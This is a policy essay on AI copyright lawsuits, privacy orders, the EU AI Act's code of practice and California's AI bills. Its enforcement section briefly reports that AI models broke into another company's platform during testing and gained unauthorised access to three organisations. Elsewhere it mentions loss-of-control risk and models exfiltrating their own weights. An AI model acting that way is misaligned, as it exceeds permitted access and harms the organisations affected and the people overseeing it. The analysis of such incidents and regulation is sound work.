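American copyright owners have no regulator to act for them, so they have to sue. The case that has produced the most money is *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, at least five million of them from Library Genesis (LibGen). Anthropic could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business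 slog".

By early 2024 Anthropic had become less keen for legal reasons to train on pirated books, and hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Anthropic kept the pirated files and spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

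Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that it had copied their books only for training, and that if training was fair use, so was every copy made for that purpose. The authors said Anthropic had used the books in two ways, to build a permanent library and to train models on selections from it. The distinction mattered because a court has to assess each use of a work separately, so a finding that training was fair use would not by itself justify the library.

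Alsup agreed with the authors that there were two uses, but he ruled for Anthropic on training, probably the one they cared about more. He called training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. He compared it to reading widely and then writing something new, and said it would be unthinkable to charge a reader each time she drew on a book she remembered. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. But Anthropic's filters kept such text from reaching users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had got through.

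He also accepted the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he rejected the pirated library, because Anthropic had planned to keep the files forever, including those it had decided never to use for training, so training could not explain why it had them. The files took the place of a library it could have paid for, and later did. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a research purpose doesn't entitle anyone to take whatever textbook they want.

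So the ruling protected authors' interest in selling books but not their interest in how their writing improves a model, even though Alsup found that Anthropic valued books like theirs for the quality of the prose. Anthropic could comply with the ruling by buying a second-hand paperback, a sale on which the author normally earns nothing. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* argues that Alsup glossed over the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market, but welcomes what he said about piracy.

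### Three thousand dollars a book

Alsup then allowed the three authors to represent other owners of pirated books. Under American law, owners of registered works can claim statutory damages, which a judge or jury sets within fixed limits, without proving what they lost. The usual minimum is $750 a work, and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. The final list had 482,460 works, so if Anthropic lost, it faced damages of about $362 million at the usual minimum and, in theory, up to $72 billion.

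Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, based on about 500,000 works at $3,000 each, and agreed to pay another $3,000 for every work above that number. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the payment per work as four times the statutory minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases. The two sides reached the figure by bargaining within the statutory range. Nobody tried to calculate what a book had contributed to Claude, Anthropic's model, or what a licence would have cost.

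Authors will receive less than $3,000 per work. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) puts the lawyers' fees at more than $101 million. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Administration will cost about $15 million more. That leaves around $2,870 per work before the lawyers' expenses, and an author who splits the money equally with her publisher will get about half that. Owners had nevertheless claimed 91 per cent of the listed works by April 2026, and the owners of only 1,802 works had opted out.

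The list included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time, which generally meant before Anthropic downloaded them. These requirements, together with the removal of duplicates, reduced seven million copies to fewer than half a million works. Many writers outside the United States never register there because their own countries don't require it. Several Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to extend the list, but the court refused.

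The settlement did not resolve the larger legal questions. It released Anthropic from claims about past copying for training, but not from claims about what its models produce or about anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Alsup's view that training is fair use binds no other court, and because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed it. He also doubted that downloading a pirated book could ever be excused, even if the company trained on it immediately and then deleted it, but he didn't have to decide that because Anthropic had kept everything. Writer Beware reports that several people have appealed against the settlement.

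### Meta, ROSS and OpenAI

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it too had taken from pirate libraries. Chhabria thought the most important harm was market dilution, in which a model trained on novels helps people produce so many competing novels that the originals sell less. He rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching people to write, because no teacher can produce countless competing works in seconds. He expected the market dilution argument to defeat fair use in many cases, but he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had barely made it and had offered no useful evidence for it.

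The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training. Both rulings, issued in the same week of June 2025, could help authors considering a suit in San Francisco. Alsup's could help if the company had stockpiled pirated books, and Chhabria's if the authors could afford an economist to measure lost sales.

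*Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, criticizes the market dilution theory, arguing that competition is not infringement. Copyright covers the particular expression in a book, not its ideas or genre, and a detective novelist has never been able to sue over other people's detective novels. This fairly describes how the law has treated human competitors, but Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether it should treat software the same way.

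A federal appeals court first ruled on AI training in September 2026, in a case with much simpler facts. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for lawyers, training it on memos derived from the headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a judgment) in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The trial court had found that ROSS copied 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was not fair use and was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had used Westlaw's material to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. The court distinguished ROSS's product from generative AI because it found existing judgments without writing anything new, so the ruling helps novelists less than it first appears to.

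The suits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft may supply the evidence of infringing outputs that the others lack. Alsup remarked that such outputs would have made *Bartz* a different case. The *New York Times*, which sued in December 2023, says that ChatGPT has reproduced its articles almost word for word. Its case is now proceeding in Manhattan together with those of other news publishers and a large group of authors. By the end of November 2026 the court had not ruled on fair use. It had received briefs from many outsiders, including one from the US government supporting OpenAI.

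### Private conversations as evidence

The *Times* wanted to see what people had been asking ChatGPT, to show that it gives them newspaper articles without payment. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. The publishers worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were the most likely to delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

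The order affected hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. If someone had told ChatGPT about a miscarriage and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would now keep it, despite having promised that it would disappear. Customers of the business and university versions were exempt, as were companies whose contracts said that OpenAI would store nothing. One ordinary user asked to join the case to object, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang turned him down, pointing out that a private company was storing the data for a limited legal purpose.

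OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended in September 2025, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In November Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with names and other identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would still leave about 2,000 relevant ones. The courts also held that the others mattered too, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on what people normally use ChatGPT for.

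Wang's order was reasonable under American procedure. A defendant can't destroy evidence because it is awkward to keep, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the defender of its users' privacy. Sampling and removing names also reduce the harm, though a person can still be identified from what she writes about her family or her job. Still, the court put copyright owners' need for proof ahead of the privacy of users who had no say. In European terms, the owners' property rights conflicted with the users' right to erasure.

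Catastrophic risk played no part in this. Even if nobody worried about runaway AI, legislatures would still have to decide how long companies should keep conversations and who may demand them, and authors and privacy campaigners would want different answers.

### Leaving it to the courts

These cases suggest that legislators could leave copyright and data protection to the courts and regulators, and use their own limited time to address catastrophic risk. Authors can sue now, but people worried about an engineered pandemic can't, because a plaintiff in an American federal court has to show that she herself has been injured or is about to be. The organisers of the Bletchley summit reasoned in much the same way when they left bias and job losses to existing institutions.

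This argument is stronger than critics of AI companies may like to admit. Authors were paid under an old statute for books that Anthropic downloaded in 2021. No bill passed in 2025 would have achieved that, because new statutes rarely apply to the past. Fear of legal trouble over copyright had also led Anthropic to start buying books before anybody sued. The Garante could act within days because it didn't need to prove that anyone had lost money.

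That last power exists only because the EU spent more than four years negotiating the GDPR. Similarly, no regulator could have stopped the release of a model for fear of a pandemic unless a legislature had first given it the power to do so. This supports spending time on a safety law now. It also shows that the "existing law" in the argument once had to compete for legislators' time, and it worked best where they had created an authority to enforce it.

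The first difficulty is time:

| Case | Legal action began | Position by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's case against OpenAI | March 2023 | Court annulled the fine, March 2026 | 3 years |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Court approved the settlement, July 2026; appeals filed | Nearly 2 years |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | Meta won on fair use, June 2025 | Nearly 2 years |
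| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | May 2020 | Appeals court rejected fair use, September 2026 | More than 6 years |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | No ruling on fair use | Nearly 3 years so far |

ROSS blamed the cost of the lawsuit when it shut down its service in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled against it. *Bartz* was quicker, but Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. That is more than six years after it downloaded the LibGen books. Over the same period, companies released several generations of models. But legislation is often slow too, and a new copyright statute would probably lead to years of litigation over its meaning.

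A court decision also helps fewer people than a statute would. Chhabria stressed that his ruling affected only thirteen authors and that Meta could still lose to others. *Bartz* reached far more people because it was a class action, but it covered only one company and two of the pirate collections that company had used. Neither case helped an illustrator whose work is in another company's training set, except as an example her lawyer could cite.

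Money also affects who can enforce these laws. The *New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024, which a local newspaper could not afford. Class actions partly solve this problem. The three plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not need to be rich, because their lawyers worked for a share of the proceeds. But lawyers will take that risk only if the likely award is large, which in copyright cases depends heavily on statutory damages and therefore on registration. A photographer with thousands of unregistered pictures is unlikely to attract such a lawyer. In Europe, a privacy complaint to a regulator is free, but the regulator may take years to decide or may turn out to be the wrong one.

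The remaining objection is that a court may make a company pay for the harm without stopping it. Under the settlement, Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files, but it kept the models it had trained. The $1.5 billion payment was less than an eighth of the $13 billion it had raised in a single funding round, announced a few days before the terms became public. Another company might conclude that it makes sense to copy first and settle later. I would not push this too far, since the settlement is the largest copyright recovery in American history and most start-ups could not survive one that size. It deters downloading from pirate sites much more than it deters training, which Alsup allowed. An author who objects to training itself, even if paid, has so far obtained nothing from an American court.

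The argument for leaving copyright to the courts is strong on compensation but weak on disclosure. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* learned what Anthropic had copied because a lawsuit let them demand its records, and even then Anthropic took back a spreadsheet showing what it had used to train which model. A short bill requiring companies to disclose the sources of their training data would help people who can't tell whether they have a case, and would take far less of a legislature's time than redefining fair use.

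### The case against rewriting copyright law

Some people want legislators to leave copyright alone for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, filed a brief on fair use in the OpenAI cases on 30 October 2026. On the same day, McSherry and Noble (2026) explained in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* why the group had become involved. They think it is a mistake to see the lawsuits as a fight between poor authors and rich technology companies, because the outcome will affect billions of people who are not represented in court. These include researchers, journalists, artists and people with disabilities, who also depend on copying without permission.

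EFF has also argued for several years that if copying for analysis required a licence, scholars who copy large collections of text to study how language changes would need one, and so would search engines, which copy the web to index it. The largest AI companies could afford licences that their smaller competitors could not, so a law meant to restrain the largest companies would shield them from competition. The money might not reach artists either, because a publisher or record company with more bargaining power can demand the training rights in its standard contract. EFF would prefer to deal with lost jobs through labour law and with the misuse of personal data through privacy law.

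The point about competition is persuasive. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion, but a university laboratory could not pay a thousandth of that. The point about contracts is a weaker objection to new law, because a legislature could guarantee authors a share. If the trouble with the lawsuits is that billions of people have no voice in them, that is an argument against leaving the question to judges as well as against changing the statute. A researcher can at least write to her representative, whereas in court she has to hope that a group like EFF files a brief. These objections all apply with less force to a duty to disclose training data, which would leave fair use as it is.

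## The European Union: copyright and catastrophic risk in one code

In the EU, people who wanted copyright rules for AI and people who wanted protection against catastrophe got them in the same law. The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, in April 2021, would have required that people be told when they were talking to a machine, but it had no rules on copyright or on the large models behind chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added a duty to disclose the use of copyrighted training data. In the final negotiations, in December 2023, the Parliament and the member states agreed on stricter duties for the most capable models. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had argued that the makers of such models should regulate themselves, which would probably have weakened both sets of duties. Both groups then needed binding rules on the companies that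 build these models, and the sudden attention to chatbots made it possible to address both concerns.

### Articles 53 and 55

General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. Article 53 of the Act places four duties on every company that puts one on the European market. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to businesses that build on the model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including with owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is usually exempt from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

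Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

The definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights as well as public health and safety, so it could in principle include privacy. But the risk must be "specific" to advanced capabilities, and a small, old model can also reveal somebody's address. A company can therefore argue that such leaks fall outside Article 55, however many people they affect.

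Neither article explains in detail what a company should do. The Act lets companies demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote one, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them in some other way.

### What the code requires

Five of the code's 40 measures concern copyright, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Another 32 are in the Safety and Security chapter, and the remaining three cover transparency. These counts are a poor guide to how much the drafters cared about each subject. Copyright already had several directives and a large body of case law, whereas the safety experts had to describe from scratch how a company should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

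*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out the code's five copyright measures. A company that signs must write down its copyright policy and put someone in charge of it. Its crawlers must not get round paywalls, must avoid websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale, and must obey robots.txt and certain other machine-readable opt-outs. The company must also take proportionate steps to stop its models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and give copyright owners a way to complain.

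None of this pays authors anything, and a company that follows the chapter can still lose a copyright case. The rules on access are mostly about crawling, but Anthropic got its pirated books by downloading whole collections. A company that did this in Europe might not break its promise about crawlers, although it couldn't use the text and data mining exception, which requires lawful access. A newspaper may also hesitate to opt out if it fears disappearing from Google's search results. Peukert and Castets-Renard only *encourage* companies with search engines to prevent that.

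The other long chapter had nine authors, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Bengio, a computer scientist, had signed both the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, name four risks that a company must always assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
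- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For biological weapons, a company might describe a scenario in which a novice uses the model to produce a dangerous virus. It would test how much the model helps, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with limits it had set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company is not allowed to release the model until it has reduced the risk. It must also explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

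Companies have two days to report that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. They have 10 days to report a death, and 15 to report serious damage to health or property or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. A serious leak of personal data might count as such a violation.

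The chapter's main weakness is that each company sets its own limits. The company has to justify them and the AI Office can object, but nobody has specified how much extra pandemic risk is too much.

The list of other risks that companies have to consider includes privacy, the environment, public mental health and animal welfare, but not copyright. Samwald and colleagues also touch on the conflict over users' records by recommending "privacy-preserving logging" as one way to monitor a model after release. They don't say how long a company should keep the logs.

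### What changed between drafts

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments from developers, copyright owners, academics and campaigners. Developers could also influence the text through special workshops, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions alongside a survey.

Copyright owners made one gain between the third draft and the final text. The third draft required companies to obey robots.txt but only to use "best efforts" to follow other opt-outs, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains. The final text commits them to obeying other opt-outs too, once a standards body has adopted them or the relevant industries have broadly agreed on them. This could help a photographer who can't edit the robots.txt file of the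 website that shows her pictures but can attach an opt-out to each image. A year later, the change had not helped such photographers much. In July 2026, the Commission was still trying to get agreement on which opt-outs would count, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

Copyright owners also lost a safeguard from the third draft. It would have required a company that got a dataset from someone else to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever compiled it had respected opt-outs. The final version only states that copyright law still applies to such data. This leaves a large gap, because many developers use collections of web pages crawled by other organisations.

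The think tank Bruegel (2025) called the third draft of the code unnecessarily restrictive on copyright, while a coalition of authors', publishers' and producers' organisations later called the final code a missed opportunity. They disagreed about how much developers should have to do for copyright owners, a dispute that did not depend on catastrophic risk.

The safety chapter provides better evidence of displacement, though the present harm displaced was discrimination. The first draft named large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. By the third draft it was on a list of optional risks, and civil society groups complained that fundamental rights had become an afterthought. The final wording is firmer because companies must draw on the longer list when they look for systemic risks, but only the four named risks are compulsory. Critics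 of the Bletchley summit had feared something like this. However, the drafters also had a legal reason for the change, because a model doesn't need advanced capabilities to discriminate. Neither copyright nor privacy was displaced, since neither had been on the compulsory list.

The AI Office wrote the form for the training-data summary separately. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed its own version, says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Office adopted the think tank's categories and its list of the interests at stake, which include privacy as well as copyright. But the Office accepted broad ranges where Open Future wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Companies are asked to list the 10 per cent of web domains they crawled most heavily, or fewer if they are small. An author whose work is on an obscure website could therefore read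 a correctly completed form and still not know whether the company had copied it.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, Reuters) quotes xAI's explanation that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI also said that other parts of the Act and the code would be very bad for innovation. Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

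The obvious interpretation is that copyright duties burden developers more than safety duties do, and there are some good reasons to believe it. Large developers were already doing much of what is in the safety chapter. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the third draft with companies' published policies and found that, for most of the safety measures, at least five companies had already written something relevant. A published policy may be weaker than the corresponding measure, but it gives the company something to build on.

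The two sets of duties also differ in who can read what a company discloses. A safety report goes to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential, and the company publishes a shortened version only where necessary. A training-data summary is public, so lawyers for anyone whose work the company copied can read it. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that these disclosures may create legal exposure in other jurisdictions. That exposure could cost far more than hiring a safety team in the United States, where statutory damages made Anthropic's potential bill so large.

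But xAI's choice is weak evidence for any of this. Refusing the copyright chapter freed it only from the chapter's particular measures, and it still had to have a copyright policy and publish a summary. It may have wanted mainly to make a political point. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both facing copyright suits in America, signed the whole code, so they presumably found the copyright chapter tolerable.

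There are also very few useful observations. Most of the 21 signatories don't make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter adds no obligations for them. Both chapters matter to only a handful of large developers, and of these only xAI treated the two chapters differently. Meta refused the whole code, so its refusal doesn't show which chapter it disliked more. It's mildly informative that no company signed the copyright chapter and refused the safety one, but we would learn more from a second company making the same choice as xAI than from the whole list of signatories.

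### The first months of enforcement

Companies had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 from August 2025, but the AI Office could not punish them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models and order a company to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It prefers to begin by discussing a company's safety practices with the company, in what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues.

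The AI Office took up copyright and catastrophic risk at the same time. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Just before the Office's powers took effect, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, had reported an expectation that it would deal with priorities such as safety and security first.

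Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose those that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, in particular how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release.

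More companies received questions about copyright than about safety, a few weeks after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's platform during testing and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about catastrophe leads regulators to neglect other subjects. But the number of letters is a poor measure of attention, because far fewer companies make systemic-risk models, and Virkkunen said the Office had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. A year of technical meetings with one company about loss of control may take more work than 30 copies of a copyright questionnaire.

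No public figures show how many of the Office's staff work on each subject, but the evidence suggests a tilt towards safety. The Commission set up the Office with a unit for AI safety, while the Commission's copyright specialists work in a unit outside the Office. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is known for work on safety, verification and control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But copyright questions mostly require lawyers and safety tests mostly require engineers, so hiring another engineer need not leave authors with less help unless the budget is fixed.

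There are also no figures for complaints. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a tool for the public to complain about AI *systems* that the Office supervises, a separate channel for businesses that build on someone else's model, and a third for whistleblowers. An author who thinks a developer's crawler ignored her opt-out doesn't fit easily into any of them. She would most obviously complain to the company itself, if it signed the copyright chapter. Any count of complaints to the Office would therefore probably understate the number of aggrieved authors.

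### What the deadline did for authors

The threat of enforcement seems to have produced training-data summaries. Earlier, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none on the official form, although OpenAI and Google had signed the code. By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries, including some from all three companies. About 20, roughly a third of those it expected, were still missing. Only one of the Chinese developers it looked at had published anything.

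The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many developers said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. No developer named the particular websites it had crawled, even though the form asks for them. The grades are the Lab's own, but checking whether a developer listed the domains takes little judgement.

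The AI Office can make a company fill in that blank, but it won't check whether the company copied a particular book, and it won't settle a dispute between an author and a developer. As the Law Society of Ireland points out, the author still has to prove in a national court that the company used her work.

The first case about generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice shows how hard that can be. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both training and the chatbot's answers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), who advises the Court, considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, and thought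 that training involves copying but that allowing it under the text and data mining exception would not conflict with the normal exploitation of works or unreasonably harm their owners. The judges don't have to follow him. If they do, owners who haven't opted out will have little to sue over, and those who have will depend even more on finding out what a company copied.

Copyright also remains on the EU's legislative agenda. In March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution calling the existing rules insufficient for generative AI. The Commission has been reviewing them and may make a targeted proposal in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The Commission held another consultation in autumn 2026, while the AI Office was investigating that summer's safety incidents. Different officials could do both at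 once, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of specialists.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the EU's digital laws in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. One of its two main bills amended the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR and several other data laws.

The AI bill moved quickly. Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026 and it took effect in July, just in time to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, most of which would have applied from 2 August. These systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply because the technical standards they needed weren't ready.

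| Rules | People they mainly protect | Effect of the Omnibus by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training-data summary (Article 53) | Authors and other copyright owners | None; enforcement began on schedule |
| Systemic-risk duties (Article 55) | Everyone, against large-scale harm | None; enforcement began on schedule |
| High-risk systems | Job applicants, borrowers, students and others | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
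| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | The people shown | Added, from December 2026 |
| Personal data in AI training (GDPR) | Anyone whose data a developer collects | Loosening proposed in the other bill |

The EU therefore kept its catastrophic-risk duties on schedule while delaying protection against a major present harm, which proponents of the distraction argument could fairly cite. But it also kept the copyright duties on schedule and added a ban on another present harm. The postponed rules apply to a very large number of European businesses, including ordinary employers and banks. Article 55 applies to a few companies, most of them American, so postponing it would have done little for European industry. That seems a likelier reason for the different treatment than a belief that pandemics matter more than unfair hiring.

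Putting both concerns in one part of the Act may also have protected them. If the negotiators had postponed all the rules on general-purpose models, authors would have lost the summaries and safety campaigners the incident reports.

The Italian authority's case against ChatGPT left open whether legitimate interest can justify training on personal data. In the data bill, the Commission proposed to write into the GDPR that it can, subject to the usual weighing of interests and an unconditional right to object. European regulators had already accepted this in principle, so the change would mainly make developers more confident of winning legal challenges. A second change would let them keep some sensitive data, such as information about people's health or religion, if they had tried to avoid collecting it and removing it would take disproportionate effort. A third would narrow the definition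 of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that can't identify whom it is about. This could matter most, because the GDPR doesn't cover data that isn't personal.

Privacy groups, including Max Schrems's noyb, attacked the package as soon as it appeared. The EU's data protection authorities supported some of the simplification but urged legislators to reject the new definition. The bill wasn't part of the May agreement, so when the changes to the AI Act took effect, the loosening of data protection was still a proposal.

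Even as a proposal, it sets privacy campaigners back more than anything in the Omnibus set back authors or people worried about catastrophe. There is no sign that anyone offered it in exchange for keeping Article 55. The Commission defended it as a way to make European companies more competitive, and would presumably have wanted that even if nobody had warned about extinction.

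## California: a safety bill vetoed, a training-data law signed

Unlike the EU, which put copyright and catastrophic risk into one law, California dealt with them in separate bills, which makes it easier to see whether progress on one set back the other. On 28 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires AI developers to describe their training data, and AB 1008, on personal data held in AI systems. The next day he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

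### What the three bills required

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill would not have covered any model existing at the time. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have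 created a state board to oversee large models.

AB 2013, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, is much less demanding. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. The lawyer Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. As with the EU's summaries, an illustrator could read a developer's summary and still not know whether the company had used her drawings.

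AB 1008 clarified that the state's main privacy law covers personal information in AI systems that can output it. Californians can therefore use their existing rights, such as access and deletion, for information in a model as well as in a customer database. European regulators had to work out a similar point by interpreting the GDPR. But unlike the GDPR, California's privacy law largely exempts information that is already public, so AB 1008 probably does little about data scraped from the open web.

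### What Newsom objected to

Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

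Newsom's second complaint fits present harms better than catastrophic ones. Whether a system handles sensitive data matters a great deal for privacy, but a model that can help someone make a virus is dangerous even if its owner sells it for a harmless purpose, such as suggesting recipes. Newsom was partly criticising a bill aimed at catastrophic risk for not addressing present harms.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major disaster before acting. But he also pointed to "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

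### Whether one bill's failure helped the others

The order of events makes it unlikely that the present-harm laws passed because the safety bill failed. The legislature gave AB 2013 its final approval on 27 August, and the Assembly passed SB 1047 the next day. Legislators had time for both, so neither bill kept the other from reaching the governor. Newsom also signed AB 2013 before he vetoed SB 1047, although he may have made both decisions at the same time.

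Signing bills on deepfakes, privacy and training data probably let Newsom reject SB 1047 without looking as though he had done nothing about AI. He makes this argument almost openly in his veto message. The message is some of the best evidence for the complaint that attention to present harms distracts from catastrophic risk, but it isn't strong evidence, because politicians usually mention their other achievements when they veto something and Newsom had plenty of other reasons to veto this bill.

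The bills differed in their expected effect on the state budget. Legislative staff marked AB 2013 as having no fiscal effect. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) marked the safety bill as having a fiscal effect, since it involved a new state body and a public computing cluster. California had a large budget deficit, and Wiener told the public broadcaster KQED that he had changed the bill largely to improve its chances given the deficit.

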